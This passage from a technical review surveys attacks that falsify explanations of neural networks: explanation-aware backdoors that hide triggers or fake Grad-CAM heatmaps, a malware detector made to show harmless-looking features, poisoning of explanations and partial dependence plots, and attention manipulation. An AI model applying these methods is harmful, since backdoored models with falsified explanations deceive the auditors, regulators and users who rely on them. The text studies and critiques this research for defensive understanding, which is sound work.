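where S is the sum of the values in the additional map, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. G can never exceed ε, but its slope is c·ε. With ε = 0.01 and c = 10,000, G adds at most 0.01 to a score and yet has a slope of 100. Its graph looks like the teeth of a very fine saw.

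The original and manipulated networks both had an accuracy of 71.6 per cent on the ImageNet validation images, and 69.0 per cent when each image had three stickers. The manipulated network's heatmaps matched the original's on images without stickers and highlighted the stickers on images that had them. Viering and colleagues chose the stickers as the target for demonstration, but the branch could produce other patterns.

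They acknowledge that anyone who displays the network's architecture can see the additional branch. They expected that an attacker could get the same effect by changing only the weights, because trained networks contain many redundant ones, but they did not test this. Their attack was specific to Grad-CAM and was not meant to change predictions. It adds the same quantity to every class score, so that quantity should cancel out under the remedy Piland and colleagues later proposed, which explains the difference between scores.

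Fang and Choromanska put the backdoor into the weights by fine-tuning networks on a mixture of clean images and images with a trigger. For clean images, the loss penalised any change in the heatmap. For images with the trigger, it used a penalty much like Heo and colleagues' location fooling (again with the border as the target) or their top-k fooling.

For photographs of 200 bird species, they used a popular photo filter as the trigger instead of a patch. For chest X-rays, they used a moiré pattern, the wavy stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. A doctor who photographs an X-ray on a monitor could set off such a backdoor by accident.

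The attacks on Grad-CAM succeeded for 84 to 99.8 per cent of the images with a trigger, depending on the network and the target, and the attacks on simple gradients succeeded for 44 to 79 per cent. Fang and Choromanska set the threshold for success separately for each network and method after looking at the heatmaps, so these rates are only roughly comparable. In every experiment, over 90 per cent of the heatmaps for clean images stayed correct.

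They also tested the original networks on images with the trigger filter applied, which shows how much of the lost accuracy is due to the filter itself. ResNet50 classified 78.6 per cent of the filtered bird photographs correctly before the border attack on Grad-CAM and 77.2 per cent after it. VGG19 lost the most accuracy, falling from 76.1 to 67.7 per cent when the attack targeted VisualBackProp, a method that traces relevance back through the activation maps without using gradients.

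In one variation by Fang and Choromanska, the network gives a correct heatmap only when the trigger is present. A company could use this to give correct explanations only to paying customers. A dishonest developer could use it to see the true explanations while everyone else sees false ones.

Existing backdoor defences did poorly, mainly because many are designed to detect patterns that change predictions, and this attack doesn't change predictions. Neural Cleanse, one such defence, flagged none of the manipulated networks. Smoothing the images worked better than Fang and Choromanska's overall verdict suggests. On X-rays, it cut the success of the border attack on Grad-CAM from 84 to 18 per cent, with a small loss in diagnostic performance. It did not help with the bird photographs, because smoothing doesn't remove a colour filter.

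### One loss for all three goals

Neither of these attacks changed the prediction and the explanation together. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, the 2023 conference version of their preprint, covered both. They fine-tune a finished network on clean images and images with a trigger, using one loss for both:

loss = (1 − λ) · C(x, y; θ′) + λ · D( h(x; θ′), r ).

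As before, C is the classification loss, here for the label y, and λ sets the balance, but λ now lies between 0 and 1. D measures how far the explanation is from a target explanation r. The attacker determines what the backdoor does by choosing y and r for each training image.

For a clean image, y is always the correct class and r is the original network's explanation of that image. For an image with the trigger, the choice depends on the goal:

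| Goal | Label y | Target explanation r |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | correct class | a pattern of the attacker's choice |
| Dual | attacker's class | a pattern of the attacker's choice, or the inverted original explanation |
| Explanation-preserving | attacker's class | the original network's explanation of the same image without the trigger |

A fixed pattern is the simplest target, because the network only has to learn one heatmap for all images with the trigger. Inverted and original explanations vary from image to image, so the network must still identify which parts of the image would have mattered, and then either reverse the result or show it next to an unrelated prediction.

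The inverted explanation is easy to spot in a photograph because it highlights the background instead of the object. It is more useful to an attacker when an analyst reads only the top ten features of a long list, since a feature from the bottom of the original ranking may look plausible by itself.

### Results on small photographs

Noppel and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. They attacked ResNet20, a small convolutional network that was 91.9 per cent accurate before the attack. The trigger was a white square with a black border, 4 by 4 pixels, which covered 1.6 per cent of the image.

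They attacked simple gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. Relevance-CAM combines activation maps as Grad-CAM does, but takes their weights from layer-wise relevance propagation. The table shows the results when D was the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between two heatmaps. In the first two attacks, the target explanation was a square. The success rate is the share of images from other classes that the network classified as "automobile", the attacker's class, when the trigger was added.

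| | Simple gradients | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction-preserving** | | | |
| Accuracy, clean images | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy, images with trigger | 81.6% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| MSE to the square | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| **Dual** | | | |
| Accuracy, clean images | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSE to the square | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
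| **Explanation-preserving** | | | |
| Accuracy, clean images | 91.6% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Success rate | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| MSE to the original explanation | 0.612 | 0.113 | 0.121 |

These MSE values are not on the 0 to 1 scale that Piland and colleagues used, since some values in the same study exceed 1. It is more useful to compare them with the values for methods that an attack did not target. When the attack targeted only simple gradients, the Grad-CAM heatmaps were at a distance of about 1.5 from the square. When it targeted only Grad-CAM, the simple-gradient heatmaps were at 2.3. Average distances of 0.12 or less therefore mean that the square was clearly visible, as the example heatmaps confirm. The attack also rarely failed on individual inputs, as 95 per cent of the simple-gradient heatmaps were within 0.19 of the square.

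Of the three attacks, only the prediction-preserving one noticeably reduced accuracy, by 3 to 10 percentage points on images with the trigger. The patch may explain some of this loss, but not most of the loss with simple gradients, because accuracy fell far less with the same patch in the attack on Grad-CAM. The dual attack produced heatmaps closer to the square and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. It is probably easier because the network can give every image with the trigger the same class and heatmap. In the prediction-preserving attack, the network must produce the same heatmap for all of these images and still tell ten classes apart.

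An auditor who tests only clean images would see little of this, because accuracy on those images fell by at most one percentage point in the table. Together with the original network's accuracy, these figures guarantee only that the original and manipulated networks agree on at least about 83 per cent of clean images, though the true rate is probably much higher.

The explanations of clean images changed somewhat, particularly with simple gradients. In the prediction-preserving attack, their average distance from the original explanations was 0.60 for simple gradients and 0.10 for Grad-CAM. Only a victim who had the original network could notice the difference.

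### Noise, opposites and originals

A square in a heatmap would make any analyst suspicious, so Noppel and colleagues also trained networks whose explanations show the same blurry random pattern for every image with the trigger. An analyst might conclude that the explanation method had failed on this image and move on. Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM reproduced the pattern almost perfectly, with an MSE of 0.000. Both methods enlarge an 8-by-8 grid of values to the size of the image, and the pattern had the same form. Simple gradients, which produce isolated bright points, matched it less closely, with an MSE of 0.091.

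Inverting the explanation was harder. The MSE was above 1 for all three methods, which Noppel and colleagues attribute to the large areas that have to change. They judged from the heatmaps that the inversion worked for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM but not reliably for simple gradients. Their second measure, structural dissimilarity, supports this. It compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is 0 for identical images and 0.5 for images with no structural similarity. When they used it in the loss, the distance to the inverted explanation was 0.10 for Grad-CAM and 0.14 for Relevance-CAM, but 0.50 for simple gradients, so the attack failed for that method.

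Explanation-preserving backdoors are the most dangerous for image classifiers, since neither the heatmap nor the accuracy on clean images looks suspicious. In one example, the manipulated network classifies a dog as an automobile while Grad-CAM highlights the dog's head. With an ordinary backdoor, the heatmap highlights the trigger. Explanation-preserving backdoors also defeated two published defences that use explanations to locate triggers.

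How much an attacker gains from this depends on whether the explanation would otherwise have shown the trigger. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found that explanation methods highlight the triggers of ordinary backdoors in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks. But Grad-CAM did highlight the trigger in the convolutional network that Noppel and colleagues used. The explanation method seems to matter as much as the type of network. In a later experiment on the same architecture, Grad-CAM gave noticeable relevance to every pixel of an ordinary trigger, while simple gradients did so for only a quarter of them.

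### Several triggers and several explanation methods

One network can hold more than one backdoor. Noppel and colleagues trained a network to respond to four triggers: a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross, each in a different colour. Each trigger produced a heatmap of its own shape. Accuracy was above 91 per cent on clean images and between 85 and 88 per cent on images with a trigger.

The paper describes the attack as nearly flawless, which fits the networks trained with MSE. When the loss used structural dissimilarity, the attack on simple gradients produced explanations that were 0.49 to 0.50 away from the four shapes, no closer than an unrelated heatmap. Accuracy on images with a trigger was higher here, at about 91 per cent, probably because the network had hardly learned to change its explanations.

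As with the attacks of Heo and colleagues, a second explanation method can expose the manipulation if the attacker has targeted only one. A backdoor aimed at simple gradients barely affected Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, and vice versa. Backdoors transferred to some extent between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which both rely on activation maps.

An attacker can prepare for several methods by adding up their distances in the loss:

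D = w₁·D₁ + w₂·D₂ + w₃·D₃, where the weights w sum to 1.

With equal weights, a single network showed the square under all three methods. The MSE was about 0.03 for simple gradients and Grad-CAM and 0.16 for Relevance-CAM. But the network's accuracy on images with the trigger was only 80 per cent, and Relevance-CAM's explanations of clean images moved to a distance of 0.68 from the original ones. All the accuracies from this experiment are whole percentages, and some are higher than the original network's 91.9 per cent, so they may come from a sample of only about 100 images.

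Noppel and colleagues think that preparing for every explanation method would take an attacker too much computation. A victim who picks a method at random from a long list therefore has some protection, unless the attacker has prepared for that method or a similar one.

Noppel and colleagues also included SmoothGrad, which had resisted the attack of Heo and colleagues, in the loss. SmoothGrad's heatmaps then came within 0.011 of the square, and the network's accuracy was 89.7 per cent on images both with and without the trigger. Averaging over noisy copies of an image therefore does little to stop an attacker who expects it, at least on this small network.

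Adding noise to the input to disturb the trigger didn't help either. Clean accuracy began to fall when the noise reached a quarter of a standard deviation, but the backdoor kept working until the noise was ten times as strong.

### Malware that looks harmless

Noppel and colleagues used a malware detector to show what a dual attack could achieve in practice. Their dataset contained 129,728 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, because a company would also have to detect new malware with a detector trained on older samples.

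The trigger was a set of rare features that a developer can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The target explanation was the ten features most common among harmless apps.

The attack worked on every malicious app that the detector was supposed to miss, in all ten repetitions. The ten highest-ranking features overlapped with the target list by 99.9 per cent on average. For one malicious app, the explanation without the trigger listed the permission to draw over other windows and a function that looks up the phone's location. With the trigger, it listed internet access and the entries that every app needs to start.

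For apps without the trigger, about nine of the ten highest-ranking features stayed the same. The detector's F1 score barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.672, because the two rates it combines moved in opposite directions. The share of malware that the detector caught rose from 70 to 81 per cent, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 66 to 57 per cent. That means roughly 60 false alarms for every 100 malicious apps, up from 36. A company that replaced its detector with the manipulated one would probably notice the additional alarms.

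The original detector was not very accurate, and the data are old. Noppel and colleagues say they did not aim to improve on current malware detection. But the experiment shows that the attack is not limited to images. It may even be easier for malware detection, because an analyst reads a short list and an attacker only has to control what appears on it.

### Splitting the work between data and input

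In an explanation-aware backdoor, the attacker must choose the false explanation during training and can't adapt it to the input later. The attacker must also control the training loss. In *Composite Explanation-Aware Attacks* (2025), Noppel and Wressnegger remove both restrictions by dividing the attack into two parts.

The attacker first plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning the training data. When the victim trains the network in the usual way, the network learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen class. In the experiments, the attacker added copies of 1 per cent of the training images, each with the trigger and the false label. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and makes small changes to the other pixels so that the explanation shows whatever suits that image.

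On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 assigned the attacker's class to practically every image with the trigger. The changes to the other pixels then brought the Grad-CAM heatmap very close to the one a clean network would have shown for the clean image. The MSE fell from 0.124 with the trigger alone to 0.001, compared with 0.015 for an explanation-aware backdoor. These values are on a different scale from those of 2023. When the target heatmap was a square, the explanation-aware backdoor did better, with an MSE of 0.047 against 0.073. Small changes to an image apparently produce a realistic heatmap more easily than an artificial shape.

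Input manipulation without a backdoor was less reliable. It changed the prediction to the attacker's class for only 31 per cent of the images when it also had to keep the original Grad-CAM heatmap. In the composite attack, the trigger changes the prediction, so the changes to the input only need to control the explanation.

The 2023 experiments also tested the reverse arrangement, in which a backdoor controlled the explanation and changes to the input controlled the prediction. The input changes switched the prediction from dog to cat for 70 per cent of images without the trigger and 66 to 68 per cent of images with it, so the backdoor and the input changes hardly interfered with each other.

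The composite attack still requires the weights of the deployed network, even though the victim trained it. Noppel and Wressnegger computed the changes on one network and tried them on two others that had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of poisoned data. The trigger still worked at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but the explanations were about as far from the target as with the trigger alone.

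The composite attack also hides the trigger less completely than an explanation-aware backdoor does. In a test of moving relevance to the opposite corner of the image, the explanation-aware backdoor removed all noticeable Grad-CAM relevance from the trigger, while the composite attack left it on 39 per cent of the trigger's pixels. The attacker can't alter those pixels without damaging the trigger, and a separate experiment confirmed that explanations are hardest to falsify in and near parts of the image that the attacker leaves unchanged.

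### Larger images, other triggers and less control

Noppel and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because they consider small images harder to attack, and they repeated some of the experiments on traffic signs. But small images may well make it easier to train on full-resolution heatmaps. Fang and Choromanska, who used images of 224 by 224 pixels, found this difficult and had to shrink the heatmaps first. Simple gradients, which give a value for every pixel, were the hardest to fool in both studies. Image size should matter less for Grad-CAM, since its grid grows only from 8 by 8 values in ResNet20 to 14 by 14 in VGG-16.

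The evidence for larger images therefore covers only prediction-preserving attacks. The dual and explanation-preserving results for images come from small pictures with few classes and solid-patch triggers. An attack on a network with 1,000 classes has to preserve many more explanations for clean images, and a trigger less conspicuous than a patch may be harder to link to a precise heatmap. Both studies measured success by comparing heatmaps and did not test whether analysts believed them.

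Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, as a company that trains models for others does. Someone who only contributes training data can't set the loss. The experiments also test the network exactly as the attacker delivers it, but many users train a downloaded network further on their own data, which might weaken the backdoor.

Both studies used convolutional networks for images, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary backdoors in vision transformers correspond to linear directions in the activations, and that someone who knows the trigger can find such a direction and use it to remove the backdoor. An explanation-aware backdoor might leave a similar trace, since the network still has to recognise the trigger. *How ViT Backdoors Affect Post-Hoc Explanations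 and What this Means for XAI-based Defenses* (Neuer, Noppel and Wressnegger, October 2026) examines how backdoors affect explanations of these models.

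## What can an attacker do with poisoned data or queries alone?

An attacker has to control the training process to plant an explanation-aware backdoor. Many people who might want to falsify explanations have less access. A data vendor only supplies records, a crowd worker only labels images, and a customer only sends inputs to a finished system. Noppel and colleagues state in their 2022 preprint that attackers can also manipulate a model through data poisoning or query access alone. They cite three works for each route, but none of the six is about falsifying explanations.

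The three works on poisoning target predictions rather than explanations. Jagielski and colleagues distort regression models, and Shafahi and colleagues make a network misclassify one chosen image. Severi and colleagues plant a backdoor in malware classifiers, using explanations only to choose the features that form the trigger.

The works on queries support the claim even less. Dong et al. use queries to detect backdoors, not to plant them. Gu et al. and Liu et al. study attackers who train or retrain the network themselves. Noppel et al. list both of these works under direct manipulation of the model later in the same preprint.

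Noppel's 2026 dissertation is more cautious. It treats the poisoning of explanations as an open research question, and its list of ways an explanation-aware backdoor can reach a victim includes neither poisoned data nor queries.

### How one false record changes a gradient

Poisoning, like fine-tuning, can affect explanations because real data leave much of the gradient undetermined. In the example of the two matching incomes, x₁ and x₂, real records ensure only that their weights add up to 3.

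Now someone adds one false record, in which the employer's figure is 1, the tax figure is 0 and the score is 3. To fit it, the model needs

w₁ · 1 + w₂ · 0 = 3,

so w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0. The false record has decided which feature appears relevant, and every real applicant still gets the same score.

This also works if the incomes match only approximately. Suppose there are 1,000 honest records in which the two figures differ by 0.01, equally often in either direction, and the correct score is 3·x₂. Write the model as 3·x₂ + c·(x₁ − x₂). The honest records favour c = 0, and the false one favours c = 3. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, chooses the c that minimises

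1000 · (0.01·c)² + (c − 3)².

The solution is c = 3/1.1, or about 2.73, so the gradient is (2.73, 0.27). One false record outweighs a thousand honest ones because its two incomes are a hundred times further apart, and least squares weights each record by the square of that distance. The scores of real applicants change by less than 0.03.

A simple check would find this record, since no honest applicant has two incomes so far apart. A deep network is also harder to poison than a linear model. Its gradient differs from input to input, and a false record mainly affects inputs that the network treats as similar, so an attacker who wants to change the explanation for a particular input needs false records close to it.

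### Surrounding a chosen input

Zhang, Gao and Su (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Outcome Interpretations of Predictive Models*, built such an attack on neural networks. They slightly alter the target input and training inputs of the same class to create poisoned inputs that surround the target in feature space, the internal representation from which the last layer computes its scores. The poisoned images look natural and are made from inputs of the right class, so a reviewer who checks labels would probably find nothing wrong.

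For a target T and a desired explanation r, the attacker looks for a poisoned input P that minimises

‖h(T; θ̂) − r‖² + λ₁ · ‖P − T‖² + λ₂ · C(T; θ̂).

The first term pulls the target's explanation towards r. The second keeps the poisoned input close to the target, where it has the most influence, and the third preserves the target's predicted class.

The problem is difficult because θ̂, the parameters the victim will get by training on the clean and poisoned data together, changes whenever P changes. An exact solution would therefore require retraining the network after each small adjustment. Zhang and colleagues approximate the solution by alternating between the two problems. They calculate how the parameters would have to move to bring the target's explanation closer to r. Then they adjust the poisoned inputs so that ordinary training tends to move the parameters that way, train the network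 for one step, and repeat. They do this with several networks that have different random starting weights and average the adjustments, because the attacker can't know the victim's starting weights or the order of its training batches.

The attacker also needs to know the network and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues assume full knowledge of both, including the parameters.

They tested the attack on 20,580 photographs of 120 dog breeds and on the medical records of 9,703 women aged 65 and over in a study of bone fractures. They picked ten targets at random for each dataset. They attacked simple gradients and CAM. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights the activation maps by the weights of the network's last layer. As a baseline they used watermarking, which blends the target with training inputs whose explanations already resemble the desired one.

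The table gives the average distance between the explanation and the one the attacker wanted, and the overlap between the features each highlights. An overlap of 0.31 means that 31 per cent of the features highlighted in at least one explanation are highlighted in both.

| Data and explanation method | Distance, watermarking | Distance, attack | Overlap, watermarking | Overlap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
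| Dogs, simple gradients | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dogs, CAM | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Fractures, simple gradients | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Fractures, CAM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The attack clearly beats the baseline, but its explanations are far from the desired ones. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, as the description of the measure suggests, a heatmap with a relevance of 0.5 everywhere is at most 0.5 away from any target. Only the CAM result for dogs is closer to its target than 0.5. In the one example shown, the attacker wanted the middle left of a dog photograph highlighted, and the highlighted area spread in that direction but did not leave the dog.

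The study doesn't report distances for a network trained on clean data, so it isn't clear how much poisoning changed the explanations. It also doesn't report accuracy after poisoning, although preserving classification performance was one of the attacker's goals.

The attack needs many poisoned inputs for a small effect. The number varied by target but was typically below 10 per cent of the training data. For the dog dataset, 10 per cent would be about 1,850 pictures. Each breed has only about 150 training photographs, so an attacker near that limit would have to use many altered versions of the same photographs. Noppel also describes the process as resource-intensive and limited to a few inputs.

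This attack suits an attacker who knows in advance which explanation matters. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a medical system that shows doctors where it found a lesion. If the highlighted area moves to healthy tissue, the treatment may go wrong even if the diagnosis is right. The attack does little to hide a gender bias from a regulator, because the attacker would have to surround every application the regulator might submit.

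### Steering every training step

In his 2024 master's thesis, which Noppel summarises, Thassilo Helmoldt tried to plant a complete explanation-aware backdoor through the training data alone. Such a backdoor affects any input with the trigger, so the attacker wouldn't need to choose targets in advance.

The method is called gradient alignment. The victim's software follows the gradient of the classification loss on each batch of images, but the attacker wants it to follow the gradient of a different loss, one that also rewards false explanations. Since the attacker can't change the loss, they change the images. They make small alterations to each batch until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction:

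∇C(altered batch; θ) ≈ k · ∇L(attacker's data; θ), for some positive k.

C is the victim's loss and L is the attacker's. If the directions matched at every step, the victim would train the attacker's model while following a normal procedure on correctly labeled data.

The attack changed the explanations in some settings, but it was inefficient and unstable. Using a different batch order or graphics card model was enough to make it fail. Random data augmentation during training, such as flipping or cropping images, also weakened it considerably.

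The likely reason is that both gradients depend on the current parameters θ, so the attacker has to predict θ at every step to prepare the right batch. The 500th batch is designed for the parameters that result from 499 particular steps. If the victim takes those steps in another order, the batch no longer matches the victim's parameters. A graphics card that rounds slightly differently has the same effect more slowly, since tiny differences grow over thousands of steps.

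The method also requires the attacker to alter every image in the dataset. Each batch takes around 100 optimisation steps, so preparing the data takes far more computation than training on it. An attacker who supplies the entire dataset and can predict the batch order and the hardware already has almost complete control of the training.

In the thesis and the study by Zhang and colleagues, poisoned data that allows for some randomness in the victim's training has only partly changed individual explanations, while poisoned data designed for a whole class of inputs has worked only when the victim's training ran exactly as planned. The composite attack described earlier avoids this problem by using poisoned data only to change the prediction.

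### Moving a decision boundary

Counterfactual explanations may be easier to poison because they depend on where a model switches from one decision to another, and attackers have long known how to move that boundary with false training data. Artelt and colleagues have studied this kind of poisoning.

Suppose a lender's model has learned from past loans to approve applicants who earn at least 30,000. It refuses an applicant who earns 28,000, and the explanation is that 2,000 more would have been enough. An attacker then adds training records of people who earned between 30,000 and 35,000 and did not repay. If retraining raises the model's threshold to 35,000, it still refuses the applicant, but the explanation is now that 7,000 more would have been enough.

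The attack changes the explanation for this applicant but not the prediction, but applicants earning between 30,000 and 35,000 no longer get loans. The attack is therefore least noticeable where few real applicants fall between the old and new boundaries, which is also where a few false records have the most influence.

### False explanations supplied with the data

Poisoning a feature attribution is difficult mainly because ordinary training does not use explanations, so the attacker has to influence them indirectly, through images and labels. Some developers remove this obstacle by training on annotated explanations, which an attacker can poison directly.

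This is explanation-guided learning, the training with expert-marked regions that came up earlier. A typical loss is

C(x, y; θ) + λ · ‖h(x; θ) − a‖²,

where y is the label and a is the annotation. For example, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf guide vision transformers towards the object and away from the background.

The annotation plays the role that the mask plays in location fooling, so whoever writes the annotations chooses the target explanations, and the victim trains the network to produce them. For this reason, Noppel identifies annotated datasets as a new route for poisoning, but does not test it.

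In principle, this route could lead to a complete explanation-aware backdoor. The loss that Noppel and colleagues use for their backdoors needs a label and a target explanation for each image, and an annotated dataset contains both. An attacker who contributes images with a trigger could give them a false label and a harmless annotation. For example, if the trigger is a small sticker in the corner of a photograph of a dog, the attacker could label the photograph "automobile" but mark only the dog, as an honest annotator would.

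The iris experiment of Piland and colleagues suggests that measuring accuracy would not reveal such an attack. Inspecting the annotations would help, at least against crude attacks. A reviewer would notice a border marked on every photograph but might overlook a mark that is slightly misplaced or omits one feature.

The attacker probably controls only part of the annotations, and the unpoisoned ones counteract the attack. The attacker also doesn't choose λ or the explanation method used in the loss, and a heatmap that the network has learned to produce under one method may not appear under another. Experiments are needed to determine how much poisoned data the attack would require under these conditions.

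### Changing the data behind a plot

Researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training data. *Malicious attacks against deep reinforcement learning interpretations* (2020) presents a "model poisoning" attack on explanations of agents that learn by trial and error. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) poison only the data used to compute the explanation and leave the model unchanged.

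A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. It is a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole instead of a single decision. To find the height of the curve for age at 20, the software takes a dataset, sets everyone's age to 20, leaves all other columns alone and averages the model's outputs. It then does the same for other ages:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, the other entries of person i).

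The curve therefore depends on the other entries in the dataset as well as on the model. Suppose a lender's model scores homeowners and tenants in opposite ways:

homeowners: 0.5 + 0.01 · (age − 40)

tenants: 0.5 − 0.01 · (age − 40)

Being older helps a homeowner and hurts a tenant. At age 20, a homeowner scores 0.3 and a tenant 0.7. The plot for age depends on how many of the people in the dataset own their homes:

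| Homeowners in the dataset | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

With equal numbers of homeowners and tenants, the curve is flat and age appears to have no effect, even though it changes every applicant's score by 0.4 between 20 and 60. The lender can also reverse the curve by including more tenants than homeowners.

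This works only because the effect of age depends on another column. If the model added a term for age to a term for everything else, different data would shift the curve up or down without changing its shape. Models with many columns usually contain many such interactions, so an attacker has subtler options than changing the share of homeowners.

Baniecki and colleagues search automatically for changes to the data that produce a desired plot. One version of their attack follows gradients. The other uses a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes copies of the dataset, keeps the copies whose plots come closest to the desired one, and repeats. The genetic version needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model and an attacker can run it with queries alone.

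A lender could use this attack to pass an audit for age discrimination if it supplies the data for the plot. Like the biased background samples for SHAP, the attack fails if the regulator uses its own data. The regulator can also draw a separate curve for each person instead of the average. In the example, half of the curves would rise and half would fall, which would show that the feature has an effect.

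### Three meanings of query access

The claim that queries are enough to manipulate a model can refer to three different situations.

An attacker who can only query the target submits an input x and receives the output f(x; θ), perhaps with an explanation h(x; θ). Queries don't change the parameters θ, so the attacker can at most produce a false explanation of an input they have altered.

The attacks AttaXAI (2022) and eXIAA (2025) change single images and need only the predictions and explanations that the system returns. Without access to the gradients, an attacker has to learn by trial and error which changes help. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so testing each one with a separate query would take too long. Attackers therefore change many values at once and observe how the output and the explanation change. If the system does not return explanations, attackers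 can compute LIME or SHAP explanations themselves from its outputs.

Queries can change a model if its owner keeps training it on the inputs or feedback it receives. For example, a fraud detector might learn from transactions that customers have confirmed as genuine. The attacker's queries then become training data, so the attack is data poisoning, with all the difficulties described above.

Attackers can also copy a model by querying it and training their own network on its answers. Explanations make this easier. The signed gradient of the simple loan score at the beginning was (0.5, −0.3, 0.9), so a single explanation would reveal all its weights. Noppel regards what a system reveals through its explanations as an open research question. With a copy, the attacker can compute gradients, test an attack, and fine-tune the copy to produce false explanations. But everyone else still uses the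 original, so to deceive them the attacker would have to replace it with the copy, which requires an intrusion or an insider.

In the second situation, *the attacker has the model but not its original training data*. In Liu and colleagues' trojaning attack, for example, the attacker reconstructs substitute training inputs from a trained network, then retrains the network with a trigger. This attack changes the weights directly and does not depend on queries.

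The same approach might work for explanations, although Noppel and colleagues used the whole original training set as clean images. The attacker needs realistic inputs but not true labels or correct explanations, because the original network's predictions and heatmaps can serve as targets. Anders and colleagues' fine-tuning loss already trains the network to match the original network's scores instead of the labels. It is uncertain whether reconstructed inputs are realistic enough. If they lie off the data manifold, the fine-tuned network may match the original on them but differ on real inputs.

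In the third situation, *the victim can only query the model*, because someone else hosts it. The victim can't inspect the weights or run an internal explanation method. The attacker is the host, who has complete control. Noppel and colleagues probably had this situation in mind, since their examples are models in embedded systems and on platforms that offer machine learning as a service.

Only the first situation is an attack with queries alone, and it does not change the model.

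### One pattern for many inputs

An attacker who can't change the model might still affect many explanations if the same alteration worked on every input. Noppel describes three forms of such a universal manipulation: adding a fixed pattern v to the input, pasting a fixed patch over part of it, and blending it with a fixed picture x*:

x + v

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v

(1 − λ) · x + λ · x*

Here m is 1 for the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Any of the three could also serve as a backdoor trigger, in which case the attacker chooses the pattern and trains the model to respond to it. To find a universal perturbation, the attacker instead searches for a pattern that an untampered model already responds to.

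*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding a single, almost invisible pattern to natural images caused leading networks to misclassify most of them. The patterns also carried over well from one network to another, so an attacker could compute one on their own network without querying the target.

These patterns tend to disturb saliency maps, which could give the attack away. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, therefore looked for patterns that change the prediction and leave the explanation alone, which makes theirs an explanation-preserving attack. They trained a second network, a generator, to turn random noise into a suitable pattern. Its loss is

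max{ C′, δ } + λ · ‖h(x + v; θ) − h(x; θ)‖,

where C′ is low when the classifier gets the altered images wrong. Once C′ falls below the threshold δ, the first term stops changing and the generator concentrates on preserving the explanation. The two goals conflict, because the pixels with the most influence on the prediction are also the ones that an explanation method should highlight.

The attack targeted ResNet18 and DenseNet121 on ImageNet, on 5,863 chest X-rays of children and on photographs of six types of scene. Its patterns changed the predicted class for 76 to 85 per cent of the ImageNet images and X-rays, and for 45 to 56 per cent of the scene photographs. Universal perturbations that ignore explanations have similar success rates.

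Ning and colleagues' measurements for Grad-CAM don't support their conclusion that a viewer could not tell the heatmaps before and after the attack apart. They measured overlap as the highlighted area that two heatmaps share, divided by the total area that they cover. For DenseNet121 on ImageNet, the overlap was 0.36 and 0.46 with two ordinary universal perturbations and 0.49 and 0.51 with two versions of the new attack. If both heatmaps highlight areas of the same size, an overlap of 0.51 means that about a third of the highlighted area has moved. The attack preserved the heatmaps better for RTS, a method that trains a separate network to draw the saliency maps. Its overlap reached 0.74 on ImageNet and 0.85 on the X-rays, compared with at most 0.68 and 0.72 for the ordinary perturbations.

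This attack requires more than queries, because training the generator takes gradients from both the classifier and the explanation method. Ning and colleagues also had to smooth the ReLU function, as attackers do when they fine-tune a model. An attacker with queries alone would have to compute a pattern on one network and rely on it to preserve the explanations of another. Ning and colleagues trained separate patterns for each network and explanation method, so their results don't show whether this would work.

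## Do the attacks extend to language models and other kinds of explanation?

The attacks described so far falsify relevance scores for pixels or table columns. Researchers have also changed models to falsify explanations of which words a network weights most heavily, what a single neuron detects, which stored examples an image resembles, and which training records shaped a decision. They have done the same to the reasons a language model gives in words. Some of this evidence comes from small or old networks.

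### Attention weights

A network that reads text turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer then combines the vectors into a weighted sum,

c = Σ αᵢ · vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the vector of word i, and the weights αᵢ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weights are easy to display, and many researchers have used them as explanations, assuming that a word with a weight of 0.4 matters more than one with a weight of 0.01.

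Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks for which this assumption fails. Like Heo and colleagues, they added a penalty to the classification loss:

−λ · log(1 − A),

where A is the total weight on the words the attacker wants to hide. If those words receive half of the attention, the penalty is 0.69λ, and if they receive 1 per cent, it is 0.01λ.

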